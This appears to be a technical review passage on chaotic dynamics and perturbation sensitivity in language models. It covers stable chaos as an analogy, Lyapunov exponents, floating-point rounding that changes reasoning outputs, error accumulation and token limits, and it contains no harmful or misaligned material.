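### Stable chaos in spiking networks

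The jump in generated text is closer to the stable chaos of spiking networks than to ordinary chaos. In stable chaos, infinitesimal perturbations die out, but larger ones can change all later activity.

*Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) reports simulations of random networks of inhibitory neurons, which suppress each other's activity. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and emits a brief pulse, or spike, when its voltage reaches a threshold. The Lyapunov exponents were all negative, but changing a single spike made the network's state diverge exponentially, within milliseconds, from the state it would otherwise have had. The average firing rates hardly changed.

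The paper explains this with "flux tubes", each of which surrounds one stable trajectory. A perturbation dies out if it stays inside the tube, but if it crosses into a neighbouring tube, the network produces a completely different sequence of spikes. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) reports that in a network of 200 neurons, a perturbation just below a critical size decayed in about 10 milliseconds, while one just above it made the trajectories separate. The rate at which neighbouring tubes move apart is called the pseudo-Lyapunov exponent, and it can be positive even when all the true exponents are negative.

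The critical size varies along a trajectory and with the direction of the perturbation. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* therefore gives the probability that a perturbation of size ε makes the trajectories separate:

P(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/r),

where r is the average radius of a tube. A perturbation of a tenth of this radius has a 10% chance of causing separation, and one three times as large as the radius has a 95% chance.

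A simple model of near ties in text gives the same formula. Suppose each token's margin independently has probability ρs of being smaller than the shift s. The probability that at least one of n tokens changes is then 1 − (1 − ρs)ⁿ, or about 1 − exp(−nρs). The corresponding tube radius is 1/(nρ), measured in logits. If 1% of margins are below 0.1, then ρ = 0.1, and the radius for a text of 1,000 tokens is 0.01. A longer text has a narrower tube because it contains more near ties.

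Tubes in spiking networks also become narrower as the networks grow. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) finds that in networks of N binary units, which are either on or off, the distance to the boundary is proportional to 1/N. In an infinitely large network, even an infinitesimal perturbation would cross it. A perturbation that stays inside the tube fades exponentially in the spiking networks but disappears instantly in the binary ones. Choosing a token likewise discards any perturbation too small to change the choice.

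The analogy with stable chaos is incomplete because the perturbed prompt stays in the language model's context. The chosen token contains no trace of the perturbation, but the model uses the prompt again to calculate the next token. The perturbation can therefore change the text at every near tie instead of dying out. It is also unclear whether texts separate exponentially after the first differing token, as neighbouring flux tubes do. Stable chaos describes the first part of the process well, but no one has yet shown that it describes the rest.

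### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

The feedback loop that Jones studies has no token threshold because it never chooses a token. Its next input is an average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, so even a tiny change in the probabilities changes the input. The readout factor in the loop's Jacobian is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's probabilities, divided by the temperature T.

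The readout factor shows how the threshold arises. With only two tokens, the leading one has the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the margin. When the margin changes slightly, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)/T:

| Temperature | Rate at a margin of 0 | Rate at a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |

As the temperature approaches zero, the loop approaches greedy decoding, and the rate falls to zero everywhere except at an exact tie between the most likely tokens, where it becomes infinite. Derivatives calculated along a greedy run therefore don't capture the jumps that change the text.

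Chaos appears at temperatures where several tokens have substantial probability. In four long scans without steering, Jones found it only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interspersed with periodic behaviour. Changing only the temperature produced chaos in 11 of 14 models tested on regular grids. These results are for a loop with a fixed prompt and a single changing input, so they don't show that ordinary text generation is chaotic.

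We can still get text from this loop by recording the most probable token at each step. To see when chaos changes that text, Jones ran chaotic loops in two small Qwen2.5 models alongside copies that started 10⁻¹⁰ away. The distance between each loop and its copy grew at about the rate given by the exponent. In seven examples, the texts first differed after 10 to 151 steps, when no token was clearly the most probable. By then the distance was at least 1.27% of the length of the input vector. Unlike in the runs with greedy decoding, a long period of exponential growth preceded the change in the text.

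### Chaos behind a repeating text

Even when the largest exponent is positive, a small perturbation may not change the text. Jones steered Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a vector representing the difference between hostile and kind statements. At a temperature of about 1.55, the most probable tokens repeated every seven steps for all 2,000 measured steps, but the largest exponent was 0.091 per step, so a tiny perturbation nearly doubled with each seven-step repetition.

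The states fell into seven separate groups, one for each position in the repeating text, and the computation went through the groups in a fixed order. Within each group the state moved chaotically, but not far enough to change which token was most probable. At the last position, for example, the most probable token was always a double line break, while its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

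Plotting this probability against its value one repetition later gives a curve with a single hump, like that of the logistic map. A map fitted to the curve has an exponent of 0.647 per repetition, within 2% of the 0.636 found for the whole loop by adding up seven steps. The agreement is strong evidence that the variation is chaos rather than numerical noise.

Of the 1,400 temperatures tested with the same steering, 182 produced chaos, and at 65 of those the text repeated exactly.

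The same loop can also produce different texts without any positive exponent. Jones proved that two stable cycles exist at one setting, using interval arithmetic, which keeps rigorous bounds on rounding errors. One cycle repeats "is it", and the other repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". Small perturbations die out near both cycles, so the exponents are negative, but the starting state can determine which text appears.

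The sign of the exponent can depend on the starting state. At another setting, one starting state led to the "is it" cycle, with an exponent of −1.29 per step, while the usual starting state led to chaos, with an exponent of +0.095.

A positive exponent is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for text to diverge, but it was a good predictor of divergence in this loop. Jones reran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic cases, changing only how calculations were grouped, which slightly altered the rounding. The states separated in 190 of the chaotic cases. The text in the last 500 steps differed in 173 chaotic cases and only 7 periodic ones. In at least 17 chaotic cases, therefore, the states separated without changing the text in those steps.

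### What remains unmeasured

Farid describes language models as having three "clocks", which count layers, training steps and generated tokens. In his review, he lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing both Jaca and colleagues and Jones. But he says no one has measured the finite-time exponent of ordinary generation, which is the rate at which an early error grows over the following tokens. The number of expanding directions along a generation and the dimension of any attractor are also unknown.

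The review found no studies of whether fractal boundaries separate different outcomes of text generation, or whether saddle points slow it down. Two other ideas are only conjectures: that prompts leading to repetition loops form a basin of attraction, and that long coherent passages are metastable, meaning that the text stays in a temporary regime for a long time before drifting away. Farid suggests testing for metastability by measuring how long texts stay coherent at different temperatures.

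He expects that the exponent for generation would make exposure bias measurable. Exposure bias is the problem that a model trained on human text has to continue from its own mistakes when it generates text. The QR method may not be enough to measure this. If it follows infinitesimal perturbations of the prompt while the tokens stay fixed, the limit set by the number of layers rules out a positive long-run exponent, even though a single wrong token could still ruin the rest of the text.

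Random sampling complicates the measurement further, because two runs can diverge by chance without any perturbation. One solution is to use the same random numbers in both runs. Suppose each run picks token A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below A's probability, and token B otherwise. If a perturbation raises that probability from 0.600 to 0.601, the choice changes only when the random number falls between these values, on average once in 1,000 steps. The perturbation therefore doesn't have to exceed a fixed threshold to change the token, and the chance of a different token is proportional to the change in probability.

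A more direct test of exposure bias would replace one token with a plausible wrong one, continue the original and altered texts with the same random numbers, and measure how often their later statements or answers disagree. Repeating the test at different token positions would show whether early errors cause more disagreement than late ones, without assuming that disagreement grows exponentially.

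## Does a positive exponent make multi-step reasoning less robust?

A positive exponent doesn't necessarily make multi-step reasoning less robust. It means that typical tiny differences between two runs grow on average, but the runs can still reach the same answer. A negative exponent doesn't guarantee that the answer is stable or correct. The effect of a perturbation also depends on its size and on whether later steps correct it.

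### Route, time and answer

A perturbation can change a run's route (its sequence of states or tokens), the time it takes and its final answer, and one of these can change without the others. Suppose a language model has to calculate 17 × 24. One run writes 340 + 68, and a slightly perturbed run writes 480 − 72. The texts differ almost from the start, but both give 408. A third run that writes 340 + 68 = 398 differs from the first only in its last number, but its answer is wrong.

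Looped models can behave in similar ways. The table shows how a small change in the starting state affects three kinds of loop.

| Loop | Exponent | Route | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts to a wrong fixed point | Negative | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Same but wrong |
| Starts near the boundary between two stable fixed points | Negative in the long run | Different | Often different | Different |
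| Passes several saddle points before reaching the only solution | Positive at first | Different | Different | Same and correct |

The loop that contracts to a wrong fixed point is the least sensitive of these, but it never solves the problem. The route and timing of the loop that passes saddle points are sensitive, as Lai and colleagues found on hard puzzles, but that loop always succeeds given enough time.

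Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how often language models' text and answers change when greedy decoding is run in two different 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. TinyLlama-1.1B wrote identical text in both formats for 41 of 100 GSM8K maths problems and gave the same final answer for 58. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for only 26.2% of problems, but its two programs had the same test outcome for 97.6%.

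Matching answers can both be wrong. In another test, TinyLlama solved only 2.3% of GSM8K problems, so most of its matching answers were probably wrong. Two programs that both fail also count as having the same outcome, and Qwen2.5-3B solves only about half of the HumanEval problems.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual results change. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so the result changed on 19 problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems with its usual chat format, the result changed on only 2%.

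### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error of size ε:

e(n+1) = a·e(n) + ε.

Starting from zero, the error is ε after one step, (1 + a)ε after two and (1 + a + a²)ε after three. Summing the series gives

e(n) = ε(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1),

or nε if a = 1. A growth rate of λ per step corresponds to a = exp(λ). With ε = 0.001, the error after 100 steps is:

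| Rate per step | All errors in the same direction | Errors with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The last column gives the typical error size when the new errors are independent and partly cancel. At a rate of −0.05, the error levels off near ε/(1 − a) ≈ 0.02 no matter how many steps follow, while at +0.05 it keeps growing until it saturates.

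The size of the new errors, ε, matters too. With ε = 0.00001 and an exponent of +0.05, the error after 100 steps is 0.029. With ε = 0.01 and an exponent of −0.05, it is 0.20, so the computation with the positive exponent has about one-seventh of the error.

In *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models*, Biswas (2026) measured error per step and amplification separately. He trained five kinds of network, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, to predict chaotic physical systems. In the tests, each network received its own last prediction as its next input, so its errors could build up.

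On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a plain feedforward network and a network that predicts small changes to the current state both had a mean squared error of 0.054 early in the run. Over the whole run, the error was 0.445 for the feedforward network and 0.194 for the other. The feedforward network made larger errors per step and amplified perturbations more, so both probably contributed to the difference.

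When the LSTM ran on its own predictions, it amplified perturbations more than most of the other networks did. This was surprising because, along correct trajectories, the Jacobian of a single step had a median spectral radius below 1, which suggests contraction. Biswas suggests that the LSTM's large errors per step carried it to states where perturbations grow.

This is plausible, but the Jacobians may also have been misleading. They measured sensitivity only to the current input state, leaving out perturbations that travel through the LSTM's memory. And even with a spectral radius below 1, perturbations can grow over several steps if the Jacobians are non-normal.

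### Where the formula fails for reasoning

The formula assumes small errors that grow at a steady rate, but a mistake in a derivation can be large, and its effect can depend on the next step in ways that an average growth factor doesn't capture well. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 instead of 56. The mistake has no effect if the next step only checks whether the product is above 50, but the error grows from 2 to 10 if the next step rounds the product to the nearest ten.

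If a difference is too small to change which token the model chooses, it also doesn't appear in the generated text, although a perturbed prompt remains in the model's context.

A model can also check its steps. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, independently, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the answer. Its probability of completing 100 steps correctly is then 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. If it immediately finds and fixes 90% of its mistakes, the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. These checks correct errors that are far too large for a Jacobian's linear approximation to describe.

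### Rounding and the answers of reasoning models

Rounding errors are a natural way to test sensitivity to small perturbations, because they change the computation without changing the question. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In BF16, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

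The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends partly on the shape of the calculation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore produce different text when it shares a batch with other prompts, even with greedy decoding. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) describes the same problem in speculative decoding, which is supposed to speed up text generation without changing the output.

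Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on reasoning in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on the 30 competition maths problems of AIME'24 across these set-ups, in percentage points.

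| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The largest figure, which Yuan and colleagues' abstract describes as a variation of up to 9%, is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups must be larger. That standard deviation equals almost three of the 30 problems. If each set-up had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, the expected standard deviation would be 9.1 points. Rounding therefore changed this model's score about as much as drawing new random answers could.

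The spread in BF16 was much smaller on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, ranging from 0.8 to 1.6 points across the four models. This is partly because individual changes average out over more problems.

The reasoning text changed more often than the final answer. In BF16, both reasoning models produced differing texts for every AIME problem, and the texts first differed after an average of 46 tokens for the Qwen-based model and 67 for the Llama-based one. In FP16, the Llama-based model's texts diverged much later, after 430 tokens on average, but its accuracy varied slightly more, so later divergence does not always mean more stable accuracy.

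There is little sign that rounding makes these models less accurate on average. Yuan and colleagues also averaged accuracy over 64 random samples per AIME problem. For the Qwen-based model, the standard deviation of this average across six set-ups was only 0.37 points in BF16, compared with 0.74 in FP32. Rounding changes the answers that individual runs give, but these changes average out over many samples.

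Differences between software packages can be larger. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a comparison of five inference engines, the programs that run language models. One reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy differed by up to 16.6 points between engines, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Some of this difference came from the engines' default settings rather than rounding.

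Higher precision makes runs more repeatable. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems gave differing texts, and it used 34% less memory than full 32-bit storage. Another approach fixes the order of additions for every batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that the results still depend on the type of GPU. Both methods remove only one source of perturbations and don't make the model less sensitive to a change in the prompt.

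### Near ties or exponential growth?

The same data help show why the texts diverge. FP16 rounding errors are about eight times smaller than BF16 errors. If occasional near ties cause the divergence, it should therefore come about eight times later in FP16. If errors instead grew exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, it would come only about 21 tokens later.

For Yuan and colleagues' two reasoning models, the average position of the first differing token rose by about 170 to 390 tokens, a factor of 5 to 10, on all five benchmarks. This fits near ties much better than fast exponential growth. Very slow growth remains possible, and averages don't show whether a few late divergences account for much of the delay.

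One example from the paper fits this explanation closely. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the two probabilities were almost equal, and the model chose "have". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. A single rounding step may therefore have been enough to change the text.

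Du and colleagues tested the role of near ties more directly. In TinyLlama's 59 diverging pairs of GSM8K texts, the median margin at the first differing token was about 0.00001, and 30 pairs had an exact tie in BF16. In matched cases that did not diverge, the median margin was about 5.9. The accumulated error in the hidden states was similar in both groups, so the margin mattered more than amplification.

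They then recalculated the logits in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the margin was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of tokens. The share of identical texts rose from 41% to 63%, and the share of matching final answers from 58% to 72%. This is good evidence that near ties cause many of the divergences. But the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

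Reasoning models may simply have more near ties between candidate next tokens. Du and colleagues found 1.7 times as many low-margin tokens in reasoning models as in chat models of the same size. Reasoning models also write longer texts, so their outputs have more chances to diverge.

### Quasi-Lyapunov exponents

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, argue that language models reason through a chaotic process. Their main measure is the quasi-Lyapunov exponent between layers m and n:

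λ(m,n) = (1/(n − m)) ln(|δ(n)|/|δ(m)|),

where δ(m) is a tiny perturbation added at layer m and δ(n) is the resulting difference at layer n. This is a finite-time growth rate for one chosen perturbation, with layers as steps. They define a similar rate over generated tokens but leave chains of reasoning to later work.

One test changed a single number in the hidden state of a 40-layer Qwen model while it read "Cats are animals", then calculated a separate exponent for every number in the next layer's output. By this measure, early layers mostly shrank the perturbation, while later layers mostly amplified it.

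Computing a separate exponent for each number in a token's vector can give the wrong sign for the whole state. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 changes each of the vector's 5,120 numbers by 0.02. Every separate exponent is negative, but the total change has length 0.02 × √5,120 ≈ 1.43, so the perturbation grew. The test also used only one short sentence and a few hand-picked positions, and it followed the perturbation through only one layer at a time.

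In the other test, Li and colleagues zeroed the smallest numbers in every layer's output while the model answered 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Zeroing the smallest 5% reduced accuracy by more than 20%. Zeroing smaller fractions reduced it by nearly 14%, but the paper gives the step size for these fractions as 0.5% in the text and 0.05% in a caption.

This is a large effect for an apparently small change. If the numbers were normally distributed, the smallest 5% would contribute only about 0.8% of the vector's length. I want to see the result replicated and compared with the effect of random changes of the same size.

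Even if the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues reported holds up, it doesn't show chaos. They disturbed every layer, so the loss combines many new errors with any amplification that followed. They also didn't compare the exponents of questions that the model got right and wrong, so the study can't show that a higher exponent makes an answer less reliable. Their suggestion that chaotic growth causes hallucinations is therefore still a conjecture.

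### Lowering exponents to resist attacks

Changing the exponents during training is a more direct test. Kuehn and Wöhrer tried this with neural ODEs, hoping to protect them against adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause a wrong classification. They added a penalty proportional to the average of

max{λ(T₁), δ},

where λ(T₁) is the largest FTLE over the first part of the run, up to time T₁. Exponents below the threshold δ = 0.05 incur no extra penalty, so the training mainly reduces strong growth.

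Kuehn and Wöhrer applied the penalty only to the early part of the run, because most of the separation between the classes happened there. In one network, they used the first 2 of 10 time units. The extra computation grows with the square of the penalized time, T₁, so this should take about 4% of the extra computation needed to penalize the whole run.

The network still separated the two classes, but the low-confidence zone between them widened, and part of the ridge of high exponents disappeared. An attack near the boundary is therefore more likely to produce an uncertain output that a user could reject.

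But Kuehn and Wöhrer don't report how many attacks succeed before and after training, and a lower exponent alone doesn't necessarily change that number. Suppose a classifier computes 10x and chooses the class by its sign. Replacing 10 with 2 makes the computed value five times less sensitive to x, but an attack that moves x from 0.05 to −0.05 still changes the class. The class depends on which side of the boundary x falls, however steeply the value changes there. The experiments also used only points in a plane, so their relevance to reasoning is uncertain.

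The STARS training method provides more relevant evidence for looped language models, since penalizing average stretching helped Ouro keep its accuracy over extra loops. However, this tests whether the model stays accurate when run longer, not whether it resists altered prompts.

### Average sensitivity and the worst case

A low average growth rate doesn't rule out a damaging perturbation. An attacker can look for the direction in which perturbations grow most, which a random perturbation mostly misses. The attacker can also choose the prompts and steps where the model is most sensitive, which contribute little to an average over many prompts.

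The FTLE measures growth in the worst direction, but only for infinitesimal perturbations around one run. A larger perturbation can cross into a region with different behaviour. In the map tanh(2x), for example, moving the starting state across zero changes which stable fixed point the run reaches.

Rewording a prompt is usually a large perturbation. "Tom has 5 apples and gives away 2" and "Tom gives away 2 of his 5 apples" both leave Tom with the same number of apples, but their tokens and positions differ. The starting states are far apart, so neither prompt's exponent describes the difference between the two runs.

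A guarantee of robustness would require a limit on the stretching at every state the perturbed runs could visit, not an average along one run. For example, if no step can stretch any difference by more than 10%, 50 steps can stretch it at most about 117-fold. Such bounds are often too loose to be useful, and they don't establish whether the remaining difference changes the answer. Testing many rewordings of the same problem measures the relevant sensitivity directly, although it can't rule out a harmful rewording.

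### When a limit turns delay into failure

A perturbation that only delays the correct answer can still cause a failure if the model has to stop before reaching it. In the earlier saddle-point example, where the distance along the unstable direction grows by 20% per loop, one run takes about 38 loops to move away from the saddle point and the other takes about 76, so only the first does so within a limit of 50 loops.

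A larger positive exponent would help here, because the same instability that makes the route sensitive also lets the model leave a wrong answer sooner. If the distance from that answer grew by 40% per loop, the two runs would leave it after about 21 and 41 loops, both before the limit.

Text generation has a similar limit on the number of tokens. Verma measured its effect by running Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with greedy decoding, changing only the limit:

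| Token limit | Texts cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

These runs used the model's ordinary mode. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, the 256-token limit cut off every text, usually before the answer began, and accuracy was 8.4%.

Verma changed the limit rather than perturbing the model, but small perturbations can also delay an answer enough for it to miss a fixed limit. When Yuan and colleagues ran a Qwen-based reasoning model in BF16, the length of its output for the same AIME problem varied across set-ups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so some runs may have failed only because rounding led the model to a longer derivation.

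To separate delays from wrong answers, one can count the runs that reach the limit and continue them with a higher limit. Runs that then give the correct answer were only slow. A higher limit won't help a run that stops by itself with a wrong answer.
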